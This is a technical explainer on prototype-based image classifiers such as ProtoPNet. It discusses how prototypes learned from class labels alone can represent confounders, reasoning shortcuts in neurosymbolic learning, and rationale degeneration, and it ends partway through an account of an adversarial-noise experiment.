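# Prototype explanations learned from class labels alone

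## How a network learns prototypes from class labels

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and a person cannot tell from the millions of numbers inside one why it labelled one photograph a clay-coloured sparrow and another a Brewer's sparrow. A prototype classifier computes its decision from how closely a new image matches its prototypes, which are stored vectors, each usually tied to a training image or part of one. These matches also explain the decision, and are shown as pairs of pictures in which a part of the new bird looks like a part of a known bird.

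Researchers usually train these classifiers on class labels alone. A class label gives the category of a whole training image, such as the species of the bird in it. This training uses no explanation labels, which would mark the part or feature that is the right reason for the category, such as the wing bars or the shape of the beak. Training therefore favours any prototype that helps sort images into species, which could be a patch of wing, or a patch of reed bed if photographers found one species mostly among reeds. It is an open question whether prototypes learned this way give people reasons they can understand and should accept.

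The usual test dataset is CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Its part annotations mark the locations of 15 parts, including the beak and wing, in each image. Researchers can leave these annotations out of training and use them afterwards to check where the prototypes are located.

A prototype explanation can be right in three senses. It is *faithful* when it shows what the model used to decide. A prototype is *coherent* when people see the same feature in all the patches that match it. It is *relevant* when that feature is a sound reason for the class, not an accident of the training set.

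A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the display for a woodpecker puts a box around its red head, next to a prototype taken from another red head. If the score actually came from pixels outside the box, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible. If the same prototype matches a head in one photograph, a belly in the next and a branch in a third, the display may show the calculation faithfully, but nobody can say what the prototype stands for. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes altered images on which a properly trained model matches prototypes to regions that look arbitrary to a person. If the prototype matches tree bark every time, because every training photograph of that species has bark in it, the explanation is faithful and coherent but gives a poor reason for naming the species. Faithfulness depends mostly on the architecture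 and on how the software draws the display, while coherence and relevance depend on what the prototypes come to represent during training, which is guided almost entirely by the class labels.

### Whole-image prototypes with a decoder

Current models build directly on one that compared whole images, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. It uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the encoder reduced 784 pixel values to a code of 40 numbers. The model measures similarity in the space of these codes, called the latent space, which also contains 15 prototypes, each a vector of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, the network computes the squared distance from the digit's code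 to each prototype, multiplies the 15 distances by a table of learned weights to get one score per class, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the prototypes are in the same space as the codes, the decoder can turn any prototype into a picture.

The training loss has four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability. R is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between an image and the decoder's version of it. R₁ is the squared distance from a prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes; a small R₁ means that prototypes are close to real examples. R₂ is the squared distance from an encoded training image to its nearest prototype, averaged over the images; a small R₂ means that training examples have prototypes nearby. Only E uses the class labels. R₁ and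 R₂ are regularisers, extra terms in the loss that favour prototypes that look real and cover the data. Li and colleagues set all three λ weights to 0.05 for the digits.

On the MNIST test set, the network reached 99.22% accuracy, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. Li and colleagues then tested the effect of the regularisers on rendered images of cars, where the class was one of 11 viewing angles. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled one another, and the set did not represent the whole range of inputs. The evidence consists of pictures from one small dataset that readers have to judge by eye, but the differences match what each term should do.

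One of the digit prototypes suggests that a prototype's appearance can be a poor guide to its role. When decoded, it looks like a 2, but it is tied more strongly to classes 7 and 8. In this network, a strongly negative weight ties a prototype to a class, because a large distance from the prototype then lowers that class's score. This prototype's weights are −4.82 for class 7, −4.14 for class 8 and only −2.69 for class 2. Li and colleagues interpret it as a prototype shared by the three classes, and they note that the 2 would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden.

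They described the explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This claim of faithfulness holds for the distances and weights. But the network classifies with the prototype vector and uses the decoder only to draw it, so the picture is only as good as the decoder. The decoder worked well for digits, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that it fails to produce realistic prototypes on datasets of natural images. They removed the decoder, which also made the network easier to train, and tied each prototype to a patch of an actual training image, so that the patch could serve as the picture. They also moved from whole images to parts, which lets a model compare the head of a bird with one prototype and its wing with another.

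### From photograph to class score in ProtoPNet

The prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, is the origin of the method that most later work modifies or tests. It has a backbone, a layer of prototypes and a linear last layer.

The backbone is the part of the network that turns an image into feature vectors. Chen and colleagues took the convolutional layers of standard networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models of several sizes) and added two small convolutional layers on top. The backbone converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Each of the 49 vectors represents a patch of the photograph. If the grid is laid evenly over the image, each cell is 32 pixels wide.

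A prototype is a single vector of the same length as a feature vector. Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class from the start, unlike the digit prototypes, which had no preassigned class. Each class has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 across the 200 bird species.

For every prototype and every patch, the network computes the squared distance d² between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity:

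similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores log(10,000), or about 9.21. The similarity falls to 4.61 at a squared distance of 0.01, 2.40 at 0.1, 0.69 at 1, and below 0.1 at 10. The curve is steep near zero, so a close match counts for far more than several loose ones. Many later models use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the vectors, instead of distance. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) compares the two measures on six backbones and attributes a large part of the accuracy gains of two well-known successors to the switch to cosine similarity.

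Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per patch. The network keeps only the largest as the prototype's score, which indicates whether something like the prototype occurs anywhere in the image. The box in the explanation marks where that largest similarity occurs, but a match in the top left corner scores the same as an equally close match in the centre.

For each class, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 kept similarities by weights and adds up the results. This sum is called the class's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because each logit is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each similarity contributes to it.

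In the conference version of *This Looks Like That*, Chen and colleagues show how the class scores add up for a test photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. A prototype that matched the bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 and a weight of 1.180, so it contributes 7.669 points. A prototype that matched the wing contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and another adds 4.310. All the prototypes of the correct class together contribute 32.736 points, about half of which come from the three matches shown. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, a similar species, the best match has a similarity of only 2.452, and the total is 16.886. The names "head" and "wing" come from people looking at the boxes, since the network stores only numbered vectors without names.

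### The loss and the three stages of training

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, and they can run through the cycle more than once. The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, which means repeated small changes in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss is

L = CrsEnt + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

and each term is an average over the training images. For a single image:

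- CrsEnt, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
- Clst, the cluster cost, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of the image's own class.
- Sep, the separation cost, is minus the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of another class.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added costs. Lowering the cluster cost brings at least one patch of each image close to at least one prototype of its class. An image's cluster cost depends only on its best match, not on the other nine prototypes or the other 48 patches. Lowering the separation cost pushes the nearest wrong-class prototype away, and all the others are at least as far. ProtoPNet introduced the separation cost.

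During this stage the weights of the last layer stay fixed. A prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so the logit of a bird species is the sum of its own ten similarities minus half the sum of the other 1,990. The fixed weights help the separation cost keep patches away from prototypes of other classes. If a patch in a photograph of a gull comes too close to a sparrow prototype, the gull logit falls, the sparrow logit rises, and the cross-entropy grows. Chen and colleagues froze the layer because, if the weights could change from the start, the network could compensate for badly placed prototypes by reweighting them, and training would do less to group similar things in the latent space.

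After some rounds of gradient descent, the prototypes are close to the feature vectors of real patches but don't exactly match any of them. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector of a patch from the training images of its own class, so that every prototype has a source photograph. Moving the prototypes could make the predictions worse, but Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a small enough move leaves confident correct predictions unchanged.

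To display a prototype, the software runs the source photograph through the network, enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, and finds the pixels at or above the map's 95th percentile. It then shows the smallest rectangle containing those pixels as the picture of the prototype. The prototype's vector is an exact copy of a patch's features, but people judging the explanation see only the rectangle, which depends on the enlargement and the threshold.

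The third stage trains only the last layer and keeps everything else frozen. Fitting the layer's weights is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all weights between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty drives those weights from −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to get rid of reasoning by elimination, in which a bird counts as one species because it lacks the features of another. Freezing the backbone also keeps the prototypes equal to the features of their source patches, which would shift if the backbone kept changing after projection. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) call the wider difficulty a "moving target" problem, in which training has to place the prototypes in a latent space that it keeps reshaping.

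Among the designs from 2025 and 2026, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) starts from a ProtoPNet that keeps the cluster and separation loss terms but uses cosine similarity. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) keeps the maximum over patches and the projection onto training patches. Carretero and colleagues keep class labels as the only annotation and the maximum over patches, but they fix the prototypes in advance and drop projection and the added loss terms.

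### A worked example

The arithmetic can be shown with two classes that have one prototype each. Prototype A belongs to the class "sparrow" and prototype B to the class "gull". The starting weights are 1 and −0.5, and ε is again 0.0001. A new photograph of a sparrow goes through the backbone. Of its 49 patches, the closest to prototype A is at a squared distance of 0.02, and the closest to prototype B is at 0.3.

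- Similarity to A: log(1.02 / 0.0201) ≈ 3.93
- Similarity to B: log(1.3 / 0.3001) ≈ 1.47
- Sparrow logit: 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47 ≈ 3.19
- Gull logit: 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93 ≈ −0.50
- Probability of "sparrow": 1 / (1 + e^(−3.69)) ≈ 0.98

If the photograph is in the training set, the same figures determine its contribution to the loss. The cross-entropy is about 0.025, the cluster cost is 0.02 and the separation cost is −0.3. If the third stage later brings the two negative weights to zero and leaves the others at 1, the logits become 3.93 and 1.47, and the probability of "sparrow" falls to about 0.92. The decision is the same, but its explanation is simpler because it now rests only on the bird resembling the sparrow prototype more than the gull prototype.

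This calculation does not depend on what the matched patch depicts. The sparrow logit is 3.19 whether the patch at distance 0.02 shows the bird's head or the twig on which the bird sits, matched to a prototype that came from another twig. The probability and all three terms of the loss are also the same, so training does not favour the head over the twig. An explanation label would distinguish the two cases, but the class label is "sparrow" in both.

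Class labels do rule out some twigs as prototypes. If similar twigs also appear behind gulls, those photographs will match prototype A closely, and both the separation cost and the negative weight will penalise the match. Gradient descent then tends to move the prototype elsewhere. A twig can remain a prototype if it appears with sparrows but hardly ever with gulls. Such a twig is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but isn't a sound reason for predicting it. A confounder lowers the loss in the same way as a true field mark.

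Chen and colleagues made claims in all three senses, with uneven support. They argued for faithfulness from the architecture, because the similarities in the explanation are the numbers that the last layer adds up, whereas an explanation fitted to a finished network may have little to do with its computation. This argument is strong for the scores but weaker for the rectangles. For coherence, they looked up the patches nearest to each prototype and found that they generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers or the feet of a gull. They did not try to measure coherence because they considered the existing collection of labelled visual concepts a poor fit for telling bird species apart. They expected relevance to follow from the design, since prototypes that set one class apart from the others should capture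 its most relevant parts, but the twig can also set a class apart.

### Supervision that the phrase "class labels only" leaves out

The network in *This Looks Like That* uses no annotations for parts of images. The abstract also describes it as using only image-level labels, which is less accurate because the network had other help from people, all of it stated in the paper or the code.

Chen and colleagues started with a backbone already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) notes in its summary of the method that such pretraining is the norm for this family of models. Pretraining adds no explanation labels, since ImageNet's labels are also categories for whole images, but it gives the latent space a good deal of structure before training on the bird dataset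 begins. When a prototype comes to represent heads, this is partly because of features learned from ImageNet, so a ProtoPNet result is not a clean test of what a network can learn from 200 species labels.

The bounding boxes are the more important omission. For every photograph, CUB-200-2011 gives the coordinates of a rectangle that somebody drew around the bird. In *ProtoPNet*, the code package for the model, Chen, Li and colleagues instruct users to crop all images to these rectangles before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test photographs are cropped too. Projection then runs on the cropped training images without the random distortions used in the other stages. A bounding box shows where the bird is, though not which part of it matters, and cropping removes much of the foliage, water and sky that a prototype could otherwise represent. The boxes therefore provide weak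 supervision about location, which bears directly on relevance.

Chen and colleagues also trained on full photographs, which gives a rough idea of how much cropping affects accuracy. The table compares their test accuracies on CUB-200-2011, in per cent. The ordinary networks have the same backbones but no prototype layer.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet, cropped images | Ordinary network, cropped images | ProtoPNet, full images |
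|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | – |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| ResNet34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | – |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | – |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 75.7 |

On cropped images, the prototypes lower accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with the two VGG backbones ProtoPNet did better than the ordinary network. Using full images instead of cropped ones reduces accuracy by 4.4 to 5.8 points, more than adding the prototype layer does with any backbone. Summing the logits of three networks raises accuracy to 84.8% on cropped images and 80.8% on full ones, though the two trios use different backbones. These accuracy figures don't show how many more prototypes match the background in full images.

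The accuracies themselves have a smaller problem. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) lists, among its corrections to ProtoPNet and its descendants, checking progress during training on a separate validation set instead of the test set. The code package fits that description, since its settings name folders of images for training, projection and testing, but none for validation. If developers use test accuracy to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, the labels of the test images influence the result, and the published accuracy will be somewhat too high. The effect is probably modest, and it affects the explanations only indirectly.

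Even though the photographs were cropped to the birds, some prototypes represented background. Chen and colleagues noticed that a prototype usually represents background when its nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, so they added a pruning step that automatically deletes prototypes with mixed neighbours. Like the rest of the procedure, this step uses class labels. It removes prototypes of foliage that appears with many species, but misses background that appears with only one species in the training photographs.

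## What class labels leave undetermined

Class labels can fail to distinguish a twig from a valid field mark. Suppose a dataset contains two species, one crested and one plain. In every training photograph of the crested species, the bird has a red crest and sits on a twig. Photographs of the plain species show neither a red crest nor a twig. Each species has one prototype, the last-layer weights are 1 and −0.5, and ε is 0.0001, as in the sparrow and gull example.

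Two hypothetical networks have the same backbone and the same prototype for the plain species. The crest network represents the crested species by a crest prototype, and the twig network represents it by a twig prototype. In every training photograph, the squared distance from each prototype to its closest patch is 0.02 if the photograph shows that prototype's species and 0.3 if it shows the other species.

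| | Crest network | Twig network |
|---|---|---|
| Training photograph: probability of the right species | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Training photograph: cross-entropy | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Training photograph: cluster cost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Training photograph: separation cost | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| New photograph, crested bird without a twig: probability of the right species | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| New photograph, plain bird on a twig: probability of the right species | 0.98 | 0.50 |

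The two networks have equal training losses for any values of λ₁ and λ₂. The later stages of training don't distinguish them either. Projection replaces one network's prototype with a real crest patch and the other's with a real twig patch, but the last layer receives the same similarities in both. If the species has ten prototypes and each could match either the crest or the twig, 1,024 arrangements have the same loss, including one in which all ten match the twig.

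The networks differ only on new photographs. If a photograph shows a crested bird flying over open water, the patch closest to the twig prototype might be at a squared distance of 2. The similarity would then drop from 3.93 to 0.41, and the twig network would misclassify the bird. If the test set were collected the same way as the training set, every photograph of the crested species would contain a twig, so both networks would have the same test accuracy.

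Class labels can separate the two networks if some training photographs show one feature without the other. A single training photograph of a crested bird without a twig has a cross-entropy of about 1.78 in the twig network and 0.025 in the crest network. Exact ties in loss are also unlikely in practice, because the backbone changes during training and some features are easier to extract than others. But the feature that gives the lower loss may not be the sound one. It can be the twig if twigs vary less from photograph to photograph than crests do.

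### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers in neurosymbolic AI have studied a closely related problem in models where a neural network extracts named concepts from an input and logical rules turn the concepts into a label. Training usually uses only the labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian makes the car stop at all the right times. It fails once a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Whether such errors can arise depends on the rules, the functions that the network can learn, the loss and the coverage of the training set, which is the problem in the crest and twig case.

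The formal definition needs a few symbols. D is the training set, K the rules, C the concepts that the network predicts from an input X, and G the true concepts. L is the average log-probability of the correct labels. According to Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, a model p_θ takes a *reasoning shortcut* if

L(p_θ, D, K) = max over θ′ of L(p_θ′, D, K), and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

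The first condition means that no other parameters θ′ fit the training labels better. The second means that the predicted concepts differ from the true ones. A reasoning shortcut is therefore an optimum of the training objective, so longer or better optimisation will not remove it.

Their example uses pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The model's probability for the label 10 is the sum of its probabilities for these nine pairs:

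p(10 | x) = p(1, 9 | x) + p(2, 8 | x) + … + p(9, 1 | x)

Suppose two images show a 3 and a 7 and are labelled only with their sum, 10. A network gives this label a probability of 1 whether it puts all its probability on (3, 7), puts it all on (8, 2), or gives each of the nine pairs that add up to 10 a probability of 1/9. The log-likelihood in each case is zero, its maximum. A network can therefore assign (8, 2) to every pair of images whose digits add up to 10 and fit these labels perfectly without recognising any digits.

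This shortcut requires a network that processes both images together. If the network processes them separately, other sums can rule the shortcut out. Suppose the training set also contains a 3 followed by a 9, with the label 12. To interpret both (3, 7) and (1, 9) as (8, 2), the network must interpret a 3 in first place as an 8 and a 9 in second place as a 2. It would then get 10 for the new pair instead of 12.

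In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) study DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. They prove that the likelihood is highest exactly when, for every training example, the predicted concepts and the given label together satisfy the rules. The true concepts always meet this condition, but other concepts may too.

The number of other assignments that fit the labels depends on the rules. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider four kinds of image that stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. We know only that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. If each kind must get a different digit, eight assignments fit, because either pair can be 0 and 3, the other pair is then 1 and 2, and the digits in each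 pair can go in either order. Fixing the second image as 1 leaves two assignments. Takemura and colleagues give four for this last case, which is correct if different kinds of image may share a digit.

They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for all large sets of rules. In favourable cases, the number of concept labels needed to identify the intended assignment grows only with the logarithm of the number of valid assignments. In the worst case, people have to label every position on which the valid assignments disagree.

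An experiment with playing cards shows that the choice among tied solutions can vary from run to run. In *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), a network learns to recognise cards from results calculated with their values. A card's value is its rank multiplied by a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) has the same value as the 2 of spades (2 × 3). Over five runs, task accuracy converged to the same level, but accuracy on the cards varied widely. The network confused or merged different cards in each run. This problem did not occur in a version of the task where every card had its own value.

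When several concept assignments fit the labels equally well, a model could at least indicate that the labels don't distinguish them. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, describe a shortcut as a relabelling α of the concepts that leaves the output of the rules β unchanged, so that β(α(c)) = β(c). They average a model's concept probabilities over all such relabellings, which gives equal probability to assignments that the labels cannot distinguish and leaves the label predictions unchanged. ProtoPNet has no comparable step. Its display for the crested bird would show a crest or a twig, without indicating that the other would have fit the labels equally well.

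### When the rules are learned too

ProtoPNet has no supplied rules linking prototypes to classes. Its last layer starts with fixed weights and then learns its own. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case, in which a model learns both the concepts and the layer that turns them into labels.

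They describe a model by two functions. The function α takes the true concepts to the learned ones, and β takes the learned concepts to a label. The true rule is β*. Since nobody has named the learned concepts, it would be unreasonable to require them to appear in a particular order or to use particular symbols. A model has the *intended semantics* if there is a reordering P of the concepts and a one-to-one renaming ψ of each concept's values such that

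α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

In a model with the intended semantics, the learned concepts match the true ones apart from order and names, and the upper layer reverses any reordering or renaming before it applies the true rule. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a model that reaches the highest possible likelihood without having the intended semantics.

In their main example, a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Suppose the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. A model can get every training label right with simpler concepts and a simpler rule than the true ones. It reduces each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracts the second number from the first. In training, the result is 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. On an even–odd pair the result is −1, and the model gets the label wrong.

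Learning the upper layer greatly increases the number of wrong solutions. With digits from 0 to 4, the parity task has 64 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 joint reasoning shortcuts when the model must learn it.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a positive result. To get the number of deterministic joint shortcuts, they count the pairs (α, β) that give the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training data, and subtract the pairs with the intended semantics. If the result is zero, every model that reaches the highest likelihood has the intended semantics, and the data are said to *identify* the concepts and the rule. The theorem requires discrete concepts and three further conditions:

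- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
- The upper layer is "peaked": spreading probability over two sets of concepts that lead to different labels never gives a label more probability than the better of the two sets would alone.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared predicting the sum of two digits, a task that provably has no shortcuts, with the parity task, which has many. To score the concepts, they first matched each model's unnamed concepts to the true digits as well as possible. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

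| Model | Sum task: labels | Sum task: concepts | Parity task: labels | Parity task: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the true rule given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck model, without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

On the parity task, label scores stayed at 0.90 or above, while concept scores fell below 0.5. The same models learned good concepts from labels alone on the sum task, where the label reveals more about the digits. On a third task, with rendered scenes of two to four objects, label scores were 0.99 and concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25.

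A second experiment used the biased parity task without even–odd pairs. A concept bottleneck model trained only on the labels scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on even–odd pairs, as one would expect if it had learned something like the subtraction rule. Labelling all the digits raised the even–odd score only to 0.40. Also training the upper layer directly on the correct label for each combination of true digits raised it to 0.97.

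Concept labels alone were not enough because they do not determine how the upper layer uses the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues note that if two concepts are strongly correlated, the layer can use either one. A network with separate, coherent prototypes for crests and twigs could still base its decision mainly on the twig.

They also tried three remedies that require no concept labels. The first adds a reconstruction loss, like the one in Li and colleagues' digit model. The second encourages the network to use all its concepts evenly, and the third trains it to give similar outputs for altered versions of an image. None improved the concept or rule scores on the parity task, although the third reduced the merging of different digits.

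### One labelled image per concept

A few examples with labelled concepts can be much more effective than class labels alone. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build prototypes from images whose concepts people have labelled. The prototype for the digit 4 is the average feature vector of the labelled 4s, and the network identifies the digit in a new image by comparing the image's distances to the ten prototypes. In ProtoPNet, nobody names the prototypes, so what they represent depends on training.

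With one labelled image for each digit, combining the prototypes with DeepProbLog raised the average F1 score for the digits from 4% to 96%. The only other training labels were sums. On a task with coloured geometric shapes, the score rose from 25% to 94%, but it was only 65% when one concept had no labelled image and 42% when two had none.

The theoretical explanation assumes separability, which means that all images of one concept lie closest to the same prototype, even if that prototype has the wrong name. One labelled image then corrects the name for the whole group. Under this assumption, the proof shows that no more shortcuts remain than if people had labelled every occurrence of those concepts.

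Real photographs are less likely to form such tidy groups. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 dashboard photographs from BDD-OIA, a driving dataset, and the concept F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, though merging of different concepts fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

Galván-López and colleagues obtained a similar result with another training method, Soft-PNet. For each training example, it keeps a list of concept assignments that fit the label and gives more weight to those that agree with the labelled images. Their clearest test is a 4 × 4 sudoku made of handwritten digits, where the training boards are labelled only as valid or invalid. A method without labelled digits classified 75.8% of the boards correctly but recognised only 31.8% of the digits. The gap makes sense because swapping all the 1s and 2s on a valid board produces another valid board. With one labelled image per digit, Soft-PNet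 recognised 98.6% of the digits and classified 89.8% of the boards correctly.

These results show that a small amount of extra information can resolve an ambiguity when the list of concepts is short and known, but not that class labels are sufficient, because a labelled concept image is an explanation label. For 200 species of bird, someone would first have to decide which features to list.

### Which theorems apply to prototype networks

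Most of these theorems apply to ProtoPNet only by analogy. ProtoPNet's concepts have no agreed true values, its similarities are continuous numbers, and its loss adds cluster and separation terms to the likelihood. Bortolotti and colleagues' identification theorem requires discrete concepts. Takemura and colleagues exclude models that learn their representations without explicit rules. The 2023 theorem on DeepProbLog assumes fixed rules, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia's result concerns prototypes made from labelled examples.

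The negative conclusion applies to ProtoPNet more easily than the positive ones. One example is enough to show that class labels can leave a prototype's meaning undetermined, and the crest and twig case is such an example, using ProtoPNet's own loss. A guarantee that training finds the right prototypes would need a theorem about ProtoPNet, and none of these works contains one.

Chen and colleagues did prove a theorem about ProtoPNet, but it concerns only the effect of projection on predictions. Let b be a prototype's vector before projection and a its vector afterwards. Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly before projection, c its class, and z the patch of x closest to b, which differs from prototype to prototype. Theorem 2.1 makes four assumptions:

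- **A1.** The patch z is also the closest patch of x to a.
- **A2.** For some δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of class c satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ). Every prototype of another class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- **A3.** Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- **A4.** A prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class.

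Under these assumptions, projection lowers the logit of the correct class by at most

Δmax = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and raises any other logit by at most the same amount. If the two highest logits are at least 2Δmax apart, the prediction for x does not change.

The theorem requires a large gap between the two highest logits. With ten prototypes per class, the gap must be at least 13.9 to 16.2, depending on δ, because (1+δ)(2−δ) is always between 2 and 2.25. In the woodpecker example, the totals for the two species differed by 15.85, although the weights there were not exactly 1 and 0. A4 also doesn't match the first round of training, when projection happens while the weights for other classes are still −0.5. A2 fails for the photograph that supplies a prototype's new vector, because z and a are then the same patch, unless the prototype already equaled that vector. The theorem therefore covers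 fewer cases than a quick reading suggests, though this doesn't mean that projection usually changes predictions.

The theorem's assumptions concern distances, weights and the number of prototypes, not what a patch depicts, and all of these can be the same for a crest and a twig. Suppose that, before projection, a prototype is at a distance of 0.005 from a crest patch and 0.006 from a twig patch in the training set. Projection moves the prototype to the crest patch. Without the photograph containing that patch, projection would move it to the twig patch. For a test image whose closest patch is at a distance of 0.141 from the prototype before projection, and with δ = 0.1, the theorem allows the prototype to move by up to 0.0069, which is enough for either move. If the other assumptions hold, neither move changes the prediction, but the explanation shows a crest in one case and a twig in the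 other.

### A parallel in text classification

Some text classifiers explain a decision by selecting a few words, called a rationale, and predicting the label from those words. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola train two networks together, one to select the words and one to make the prediction. The training texts have labels but no marked rationales. The loss penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered words.

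This design does not guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the predictor receives only the selected words. The selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information about the label. For example, it could select a comma in every favourable beer review and a full stop in every unfavourable one. The predictor could learn this code and label every review correctly, although neither punctuation mark is a reason for the label. The loss would be as low as with a sensible selection of the same length.

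Yu, Chang and colleagues identify this failure, which they call degeneration, in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and train the selector to make that prediction difficult. If the selector chose only a comma, the remaining words would still reveal the reviewer's opinion, and the loss would increase. This removes the advantage of the punctuation code but does not ensure that the selected words are sound reasons. A word that merely correlates with the label in the training data can still help the predictor.

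The same problem can affect images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues show that training a selector and a predictor together allows the selection to encode the prediction. For example, the selector could indicate the class by the position of a single pixel, whatever that pixel shows. To detect such codes, they evaluate selections with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input, which could not have learned the selector's code.

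ProtoPNet has no separate selector, and projection ties each prototype to features of a real training patch, so this result also applies to it only by analogy. The similarity is that both systems train their components jointly. ProtoPNet's backbone processes the whole photograph before the network chooses the best-matching patch, and a patch's feature vector can contain information from well outside the displayed box. A match on what looks like a wing could therefore depend partly on the head or the background.

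## Experiments that alter the image or replace the prototypes

Theory shows that a prototype can represent the wrong thing without raising the loss, but it doesn't show how trained networks behave. Researchers have tested trained networks by slightly altering photographs to see where the prototypes then match, and by replacing the prototypes to see whether the predictions stay the same.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues first stated the problem in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to people. A pair of pictures explains a decision only when the viewer sees the resemblance that the network measured. Otherwise, the viewer would have to make sense of the feature vectors, which come from a backbone that nobody can interpret.

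Half of this condition, taken literally, is too strict for distinguishing bird species. The heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow look alike to most people, yet the separation cost trains the network to keep such patches apart. A fairer requirement is that the network treat two versions of the same photograph alike when people can barely distinguish them. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the condition with altered versions of the same photographs.

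### Noise that moves a match

For the noise experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200-2011 with the settings of Chen and colleagues, using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. They took a correctly classified test photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. Let S be the grid positions of that match and S′ the positions to which they wanted to move it, such as the stomach. They then searched for noise that maximises

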